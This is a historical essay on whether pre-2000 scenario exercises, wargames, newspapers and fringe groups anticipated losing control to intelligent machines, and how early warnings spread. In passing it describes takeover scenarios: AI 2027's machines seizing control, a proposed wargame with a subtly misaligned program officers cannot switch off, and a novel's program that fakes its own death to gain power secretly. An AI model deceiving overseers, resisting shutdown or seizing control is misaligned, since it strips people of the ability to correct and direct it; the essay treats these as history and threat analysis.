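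Near the end they explained how planners could construct scenarios from three axes. One would run from flesh-and-blood humans to mechanical robots, another from full human rights to none, and a third from stationary machines to mobile ones. Taking only the ends of each axis gives eight combinations. For example, a stationary machine with full rights might be a court computer that nobody was allowed to switch off, while a mobile machine without rights might be a household robot that its owner could destroy. A planner could then ask what laws, judges and procedures the courts would need in each case.

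McNally and Inayatullah proposed this exercise but did not carry it out. Their paper still comes closest, among these planning documents, to studying machine intelligence for its own sake. The main danger they discuss is legal disorder. They thought robots would most likely gain rights during a crisis that threatened the system with anarchy, and that AI might itself cause such a crisis, but they didn't describe how.

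### Wild cards and the Air Force in 2025

In *Out of the Blue* (1997), the American futurist John Petersen collected unlikely events that would have a very large impact. He called them wild cards and used a set of factors to score how much each would affect people. Some are about machine intelligence, including computers that think like humans and a machine that becomes aware of itself. Machine intelligence was only one of the book's several dozen subjects, which also included an asteroid impact.

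A catalogue like this can remind planners of something they have left out, but it is less useful for deciding what to do, because each entry describes one event, and the danger from machines depends on how people respond. Trust makes no difference to an asteroid's path, but a self-aware machine might be harmless in one laboratory and dangerous in another that had already connected it to a weapon.

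The US Air Force worked out its futures more systematically. Its chief of staff, General Ronald Fogleman, ordered a study of the capabilities that the United States would need in 2025 to remain dominant in air and space. The Air University in Alabama completed the study, *Air Force 2025*, in 1996. Its planners chose three forces that would shape the future: how far Americans involved themselves in the world, how fast technology advanced and spread, and how widely power was distributed. Each force had two extremes, which again gives eight combinations, and the planners developed several into detailed worlds. In one, called Digital Cacophony, rapidly spreading technology gave individuals enormous power. In another, multinational corporations dominated international affairs.

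Other teams proposed future systems, including uncrewed combat aircraft, and analysts compared how useful the systems would be. This was proper scenario planning, because the imagined worlds helped to test decisions about what to buy. The planners assumed artificial intelligence as part of the background, since the proposed systems would need it to sort information, advise commanders and fly aircraft. They treated better AI mostly as something the Air Force should want.

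None of the three forces concerned whether machines would follow their commanders' intentions. Adding this as a fourth force would have doubled the number of combinations to sixteen. The planners could then have asked whether uncrewed aircraft were still a good purchase if they sometimes pursued the wrong goal. A purely technical test would not settle that, since the answer would depend heavily on whether the enemy had such aircraft too.

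### Programs that played national leaders

Wargames add an opponent. The Institute for the Future's *Our Future History* quotes Olaf Helmer explaining in 1967 that this helps because experts who face an intelligent opponent in a simulated conflict have to consider many things outside their narrow specialties. Helmer's earlier panel on war had suggested games between American and Soviet military planners, possibly with each side taking the other's role.

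In the 1980s RAND built a wargame, mainly for the Pentagon, in which programs could take the players' places. The RAND Strategy Assessment System simulated a conflict between the United States and the Soviet Union. One program played the American leaders, another the Soviet leaders, and a third the governments of other countries. People could take over any of these roles.

The game ran in a cycle. A military model calculated the movements and losses of the two sides until something important happened, such as a defeat or the first use of nuclear weapons. The program for the affected side then assessed the situation, using rules about that side's aims and its willingness to take risks. It could keep its war plan or choose another, for example by escalating or trying to end the war. The military model then carried out its orders.

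RAND's researchers wanted to combine the human decisions of a wargame with the repeatability of a computer model. Comparing two kinds of Soviet leader and two kinds of American leader in five crises, for example, takes 2 × 2 × 5 = 20 games. If each game takes a week with human players, senior officers would spend 20 weeks playing, and they would learn from each game and play the next one differently. A program can play all 20 by the same rules, and analysts can change one rule to see whether the result changes.

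The game used AI programs to stand in for human leaders, but its scenario did not include AI itself as a danger. If the Soviet program launched its missiles too readily, the analysts might conclude that a real Soviet leader could do the same, or that they had written a bad rule, but not that a computer had seized control of the Soviet Union.

A game about AI going wrong needs a different set-up, even with the same equipment. The American side might consist of officers and a program that advises them or commands some of their forces. The program's goal would differ slightly from theirs, and they would not know how. They would have to decide when to follow its advice, what evidence would make them stop, and whether they could risk switching it off during a war. Someone else would play the Soviet side, which would have its own machine. Such a game could test whether people give up control because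 they fear their rivals, as Cade had predicted. The 1983 film *WarGames* came closer to this than RAND's system did, but scriptwriters decided how its characters behaved.

A useful game of this kind would have been hard to run. No computer of the 1980s had the abilities that Good or Vernor Vinge described, so a person would have had to play the part of a machine far more intelligent than any person. But players could have studied a less capable machine that was fast and useful but wrong. Norbert Wiener had described such a machine in 1960, one that wins a nuclear war "on points", and his description could almost have served as instructions for a game.

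### *The Day After in Cyberspace*

RAND used human players for its exercise on computer attacks, *The Day After in Cyberspace*, which it ran several times in 1995 for officials and people from industry. It was set during a crisis in the Persian Gulf in 2000. Iran threatened Saudi Arabia and the United States prepared to send troops, while attacks on computers disrupted telephones, transport, banks and oil production in several countries.

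The players met in small groups that advised the president. They dealt first with the start of the crisis and then with a worse stage of it. Finally, they returned to the present and discussed what the government should do to prevent such a crisis or prepare for it. This last step is a good way to turn a scenario into decisions, because players who have just failed to restore a telephone network can say what they wish somebody had done five years earlier.

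The exercise dealt with dependence on computers, a danger Weizenbaum had stressed, but its computers failed because people attacked them. No machine had a goal of its own or made an important decision, so the exercise did not cover machine intelligence. The same three steps could have covered it. The players might have started with a government's trusted planning system giving strange advice, moved to a stage where nobody could turn it off, and then returned to 1995 to discuss safeguards.

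### The answer

No known scenario exercise or wargame from before 2000 was about losing control to intelligent machines. The table shows how close the most likely candidates came.

| Work | What it was | Place of machine intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Gordon and Helmer, 1964 | Delphi forecast | One subject among many; no warning about control |
| *The Year 2000*, 1967 | Forecasts and scenarios | An important possibility, outside the main scenarios |
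| RAND Strategy Assessment System, 1980s | Wargame | A tool that played human leaders |
| McNally and Inayatullah, 1988 | Essay proposing scenarios | The main subject, mostly as a legal question |
| *The Day After in Cyberspace*, 1995 | Wargame | Absent |
| *Air Force 2025*, 1996 | Scenario planning | A background assumption |
| *Out of the Blue*, 1997 | Catalogue of unlikely events | The subject of a few entries |

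The most serious treatments of machine intelligence were essays and lists, which are cheap to produce. The exercises that cost the most and involved officials were about war, weapons and computer attacks. This fits the view that serious foresight existed but was directed at other dangers. It also counts against the claim that planners lacked the methods, since RAND had both the programs and the players.

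*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, follows a fictional company as its AI takes over AI research. In one ending the machines seize control, and in another a slowdown lets people keep it. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) sharply shortened the project's earlier forecasts. All its authors now thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial and deliberate slowdown.

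### What a failed search can show

Someone may have run a game about machine intelligence before 2000 without leaving a public record. Gordon and Helmer wrote that a classified inquiry into future weapons would presumably have produced more items and better dates. Oxenfeldt noted that soon after the Second World War, futurists did considerable work for the Defense and State Departments that the public saw only later. Even the public record is too large to search completely. In a critique of the Delphi method, RAND counted hundreds of published Delphi studies by companies, governments and universities, including some in the Soviet Union and Japan.

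How much a failed search should change anyone's mind depends on how likely it was to succeed. Suppose a historian begins by thinking there is a 30 per cent chance that somebody held such a game. If the search would have found half of all such games, the chance after it fails is:

0.3 × 0.5 / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7) ≈ 0.18

The historian should still put the chance that the game took place at 18 per cent. If the search would have found nine games in ten, the chance falls to about 4 per cent. If it would have found only one in ten, the chance is still about 28 per cent, and the search has barely changed the historian's estimate.

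A large programme is much easier to find than an afternoon's discussion. RAND developed its Strategy Assessment System for the Pentagon to study nuclear war, but still published reports on how it worked. A programme of similar size about machines escaping control would probably have left contracts, manuals or former staff who mentioned it later. Not finding one is therefore fairly good evidence that none existed. It is weak evidence against a single secret game with a dozen players, whose only record might have been a discarded memorandum.

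The behaviour of well-informed people is further evidence that no exercise covered machine intelligence. In 1970 Good called for an organisation to study the danger, and Michie spent much of that decade trying to hold a second meeting. Neither wrote as if somebody were already doing the work. But they might not have known about a secret exercise, so this is mostly evidence against an open one.

A search can also fail because it uses the wrong words. The most relevant question in the 1964 study was about "significant intelligence", and it survives mainly in an appendix of old questionnaires. *The History of AI Rights Research* (Harris, 2022) describes a similar case. A systematic search for work on the moral standing of artificial beings found nothing that treated the subject in much depth before McNally and Inayatullah's 1988 paper. By following citations, Harris then found a 1985 article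 by the philosopher William Lycan that discussed the rights of artificial humans in some depth. The article was mainly about abortion, so few people looking for work on robots would have read it. A wargame about a machine out of control could likewise be in a file about command posts, air defence or software reliability.

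## How far the warnings reached and what they changed

Newspaper coverage is a better guide to how far the fear of intelligent machines had spread than a secret wargame, which could have influenced only a few planners. Warnings in newspapers could reach voters and politicians.

### Fear of losing control in *The New York Times*

Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, examined more than 3 million articles that *The New York Times* published between January 1986 and May 2016. They kept only the paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", which left just over 8,000. Three paid online workers rated each paragraph for relevance to AI and for optimism, and marked any hopes and concerns it expressed. One concern was that people would lose control of powerful AI systems, such as Skynet, the murderous computer network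 in the *Terminator* films.

A paragraph counted as expressing a concern if any of the three workers thought it did. Fast and Horvitz tested this rule on a different concern, military uses of AI, and found that about one label in five was wrong. Requiring two workers to agree removed the errors but lost 41 per cent of the genuine cases. Fast and Horvitz checked only paragraphs that at least one worker had marked, so they could not tell how many cases all three had missed.

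They calculated the share of each year's AI articles that had at least one paragraph about losing control of AI. In recent years the share was more than three times what it had been in the 1980s. They show the 1990s only as a line on a graph, but the numbers behind it must be small, because they found 231 mentions of losing control in thirty years, fewer than eight a year on average, and the newspaper's coverage of AI was lowest in 1995. If a newspaper publishes 20 articles on AI in a year, one review of a film about a robot revolt can raise the share by five percentage points.

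The share of AI articles that mention a danger measures how often journalists raised it when they wrote about AI, not how many people read about it or believed in it. If 4 of a newspaper's 200 articles on AI mention losing control in one year, and 2 of 50 do so ten years later, the share has doubled from 2 to 4 per cent, but readers have half as many articles in which to come across the idea. The search also missed articles that used only terms such as "thinking machines" or "computers", which probably matters more for the earlier years.

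The newspaper associated AI with space weapons in the late 1980s and with chess in the late 1990s. The link with science fiction was strongest in the early 1990s. Concern that AI was making too little progress peaked in 1988. Readers who learned that machines still could not recognise objects had little reason to fear that machines would take over. Over the whole period, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one.

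For 1956 to 1986, Fast and Horvitz had only short summaries of articles. Just 40 of these mention AI, the first in 1977, and 247 mention robots. The summaries from the 1950s link robots with missiles, and those from the 1960s and 1970s link them with space. Summaries from the early 1980s mention a worry about jobs and a factory worker killed by a robot arm. This is too little to show a trend, and the summaries could easily have left out warnings that appeared in the full articles.

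In 1949 Norbert Wiener wrote a newspaper article that ended by telling people to be humble in using machines, or else "be arrogant and die". According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, the editor rejected the first two drafts, then asked for another copy of the first. The editor seems to have wanted the article, so its failure to appear is not good evidence that the press thought the danger absurd.

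Many people can know about a fear without any government acting on it. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) contrasts two older cases. Victorian intellectuals knew the "coal question", the fear that industrial civilisation would end when the coal ran out, but it made almost no impression on the public. After the First World War, the fear that new weapons would destroy civilisation spread everywhere, drew in statesmen, and helped to produce the League of Nations and a treaty limiting warships.

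Before 2000, films had made the fear of machine takeover far more familiar than the coal question ever was, but the fear had no more effect on governments. Familiarity was evidently not enough without experience, and while millions of people had lived through the war, nobody had ever lost control of anything important to an intelligent machine.

### Who heard the arguments

Powell's partial list of the papers that the AI researcher Donald Michie chose for the 1972 meeting at Villa Serbelloni includes I. J. Good's article on the ultraintelligent machine and Joseph Weizenbaum's essay on the computer's effect on society, but not Wiener's 1960 paper on machines with the wrong purpose. Michie and Good had been close friends since their wartime work as codebreakers, so Good's warning probably reached Michie through their friendship as much as through journals. When Michie later planned a course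 at Edinburgh that covered the social aspects of AI, the only preliminary reading he recommended was the 1973 Delphi study, which covered products but not the possibility of machines taking over.

Good's argument reached some people outside this circle. *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes a 1974 article by Julius Lukasiewicz, who used Good's term and repeated his claim that human survival may depend on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Lukasiewicz added that the machine might instead take over and make people redundant. He doubted that a merely intelligent person could predict its effects.

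By 1980 nobody appears to have started the association that Good had wanted, though officials had not simply ignored the warnings. American military funders and the Rockefeller Foundation had both listened to experts, who had not asked them for anything. John McCarthy had advised the military funders in 1973 to wait, and the foundation had the Serbelloni group's signed conclusion that machine intelligence needed more time.

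### Nanotechnologists and extropians

The groups that discussed the long-term future of intelligent machines in the 1980s and 1990s were small and mostly private. Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute in California in 1986 to prepare society for nanotechnology, which means building things atom by atom. Foresight Institute's *1989*, an account of its first conference, reports that 150 people from three continents attended, including some from IBM, Bell Labs and the University of Tokyo. One speaker, Ralph Merkle, discussed systems that copy themselves. Global Business Network, a scenario-planning firm, co-sponsored the conference.

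According to MIT Technology Review, more than half the talks dealt with policy, the theory of computation, the effects of nanotechnology on society, and Drexler's proposed molecular assemblers. The conference brought scenario planners together with people who thought about dangerous machines, but it was about the possibility of very small machines rather than very intelligent ones. Most scientists did not accept Drexler's ideas about assemblers, which limited the institute's authority.

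In February 1999 Foresight held a workshop in Monterey, California, to draft guidelines for nanotechnology. One guideline was that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural environment. That rule would address part of what had worried the NASA team in 1980. But the guidelines were voluntary and applied to machines that nobody could yet build, so they had little immediate effect on anyone's work.

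The extropians were more interested in AI itself. They wanted to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. According to *The Subculture*, Max More and Tom Morrow printed only fifty copies of the first issue of their magazine, *Extropy*, in 1988. In a comment published by Roots of Progress, a founder of the Extropy Institute recalled that two graduate students had started it with no money. More (1997), in *Extropy Institute information*, listed 17 issues of the magazine, an email list founded in 1991 and a 1995 conference with Marvin Minsky as keynote speaker. The institute had held four conferences by the end of 1999.

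The email list was the movement's largest product. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* contains about 130,000 messages from 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, an average of about 45 a day. But the number varied a lot. In *Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)*, NetSurfer (1994) forwarded a weekly count of just 24 messages from 21 people. The archive also includes several years after 1999 and covers subjects from Mars to freezing the dead, so its total doesn't measure how much members wrote about the dangers of AI before 2000.

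The early discussions could not warn the public because the members had agreed to keep them private. Publishing them would require permission from everyone involved. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young member, once thought the early messages were lost and compared this to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. More, who had kept nearly all of them, told him to relax. Historians may therefore still find arguments in these messages that nobody has credited to the people who made them.

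In public, the movement was mostly hopeful. In his 1997 description of the institute, More listed the development of AI among its goals, along with longer lives and settlements in space, without mentioning any danger from it. The Observer's *The Tommorow People* (1995) told British readers about the Californian extropians' interest in immortality, time travel and moving human minds into computers, but did not mention that any of them thought AI might be dangerous.

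The philosopher Nick Bostrom joined the list in the 1990s. Ough (2025), in *The Misfit Prodigy*, describes Bostrom's studies in philosophy, physics and computational neuroscience, and his part in founding the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. That year Bostrom published "How Long Before Superintelligence?", in which he argued that AI would surpass humans within the first third of the 21st century. *AI Risk & Opportunity* classes the paper as a forecast of when AI would arrive, not as a contribution on its risks. Bostrom later founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. In his history of the institute, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) cites another early paper as evidence that its members had discussed the risks for many years, but the subject did not become a core part of the institute's research until about 2009.

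Yudkowsky was not yet issuing warnings; his excitement about AI later turned to terror, according to Ough. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Burden and colleagues say originally intended to build a safe advanced AI itself. The institute was founded thirty years after Good had asked for an organisation devoted to the subject, though he had wanted it to study such a machine rather than build one. In April 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, who had attended Foresight's 1989 conference, published an essay in *Wired* that brought the fear of self-replicating and intelligent machines to a much larger audience.

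### Why biologists paused

Biologists in the 1970s also worried about their own research, and they changed how they did it within about two years. They had learned to insert DNA from one organism into another. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned an experiment that could have put genes from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a human gut bacterium. Other scientists asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped, and Berg put off that part of the work.

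In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments until they better understood the risks. About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California the following February. They agreed that most work could resume with precautions that matched the estimated danger, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, but that some experiments were too dangerous to do yet. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main funder of American biomedical research, issued guidelines based on these ideas and made compliance a condition of its grants.

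The most important difference from AI was that the biologists faced a specific hazard. Berg could name the virus, the bacterium and the experiment, while the researchers at Villa Serbelloni could describe bad futures but could not identify a program that somebody was about to run and that should be stopped. The biologists could also choose a safeguard without fully understanding the danger, because a sealed room contains an unknown microbe as effectively as a known one.

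The size of the field explains less, because both fields were small. Few laboratories could do the new DNA experiments in 1974, which made it easier for a letter from eleven scientists to stop them. In AI, a few conferences and laboratories brought most of the leading researchers together. If they had agreed on a rule, they could have told nearly everyone it applied to.

AI also had funders who could have enforced a rule. The Defense Department's research agency paid for much of the American work, and a single British council had the power to cripple Michie's robot project by not renewing his grant. These funders could have required, for example, an independent check of any program that changed its own instructions. Nobody with influence asked them to, and a military agency had less reason than a health agency to slow its own research for public safety.

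The organisers at Asilomar also kept to a narrow agenda, leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. This made agreement easier to reach but left some of the most serious questions to others. The Serbelloni group tried to cover everything from unemployment to tyranny in five days. A meeting about one practical matter, such as who should check the programs that hospitals and banks relied on, might have achieved more.

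The disaster biologists feared did not occur, and the National Institutes of Health began to relax the guidelines within a few years. This does not make the pause a mistake, since nobody could have been confident of the result in 1974 and the most worrying experiments waited only a short time. The episode shows that scientists can adopt precautions under uncertainty and drop them when they know more. McCarthy had argued for the opposite order, understanding intelligence first and then deciding how to control it.

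AI researchers met at Asilomar in 2009, 34 years after the biologists met there, to discuss the long-term future of their field. *The New York Times* put a story about the meeting on the front page, and the newspaper's coverage of AI rose steeply from late that year. Fast and Horvitz mention the story as a possible influence but do not claim to know the cause, and neural networks were also improving at the time.

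### Lists of warnings and what they leave out

The record of early warnings depends on who selected it. Luke Muehlhauser compiled *AI Risk & Opportunity* in 2012, when he ran the institute that Yudkowsky founded, and included only new ideas up to 1993. One reader objected that leaving out all the sceptics made it "cherry picked". Muehlhauser asked who had criticised these ideas before 1993, and the reader replied that people rarely bother to criticise a hypothesis until it becomes popular.

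Both overlooked Arthur Samuel, Margaret Boden and the editor of Good's 1962 chapter, who had all raised objections well before 1993. Samuel's prompt reply to Wiener suggests that some scientists took the idea seriously enough to refute it.

Muehlhauser could fairly answer that a list of new ideas need not include objections, but such a list cannot show how common a belief was. Ten worried researchers would produce the same list of warnings whether their field had ten members or a hundred. Michie's 1972 poll, despite its faults, is better evidence of how common the worry was because it also counted people who thought the risk negligible.

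A list of new ideas is an even worse guide to how far those ideas spread. Muehlhauser included Thomas Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), in which a program spreads through computer networks, improves itself and fakes its own death so that it can gain power in secret. He declined a reader's suggestion to add *The Terminator* because his list was for new ideas and the film had contributed none. But the film surely introduced more people to the danger than most of the works on his list.

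Muehlhauser also described the old texts in new language, writing that Ryan's program makes a "treacherous turn", a phrase from a book Bostrom had not yet published. Such labels help readers compare arguments, but they can make scattered stories and papers look like steps towards a theory their authors had never heard of. Readers of a companion post, *AI Risk and Opportunity*, complained that it treated Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson as famous historical figures when they were still mid-career.

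Popular accounts can simplify the disagreements even more. *Researchers in 1964 were already warning about the risks of AI* (Kahn, 2024) introduces an old article from *Fortune*'s archive. Its headline appears above a picture of Arthur Samuel, even though he spent two decades denying that intelligent machines were a threat.

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that most histories of the Singularity overlook Henry Adams, an American historian who proposed a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904. Adams extended the doubling rate of coal production to human thought and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Including him makes the idea of runaway progress look older but not necessarily better supported, since he didn't show that coal production and thought follow the same law.

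Fisher and Severini think disagreements about whether AI will transform society depend more on beliefs about history than on technical knowledge. This fits Adams and some later writers who relied on long trends. It fits Wiener, Weld and Etzioni less well, because their arguments are about what a machine does with a badly chosen goal, and a critic can examine those arguments without any view of history.

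Powell argues that insiders wrote the first histories of AI and tended to celebrate its pioneers, while later historians concentrated on Weizenbaum as a lonely critic. Both versions leave out researchers who defended the field and also worried about it. The archives of the Serbelloni meeting show that such people existed, and Powell is right that they then postponed action. But her evidence is strongest for ten men at one meeting. She also criticises the group for concentrating on machines with human-level abilities and neglecting more immediate harms. Yet many of the dangers on the group's list, such as surveillance and systems too complex to understand, could arise without such machines.

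People disagree more broadly about whether old warnings should make us more or less worried. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* points out that the prophecies of Samuel Butler and Wiener did not come true. One of its readers replied that a long history of concern suggests the concern is justified. Neither argument is strong. People can repeat a mistake for a century, and Wiener's main warning was conditional on people giving a machine the wrong purpose and being unable to interfere in time.

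Palladium makes the sceptical case more fully, listing failed predictions that radiation, overpopulation, pollution or resource depletion would destroy civilisation. *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule*, by a scholar of such fears, adds that some earlier panics came from faulty or misread science. These examples give good reason to ask for an argument before accepting a new prediction of doom.

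But some of the predictions on Palladium's list may have failed because people acted on them. By its own account, most wealthy countries made industry install pollution controls in the 1970s, and manufacturers replaced the chemicals damaging the ozone layer. A prediction that failed for this reason doesn't show that the danger was unreal. Predictions of human extinction have a further problem as evidence, because nobody would be left to list one that came true.
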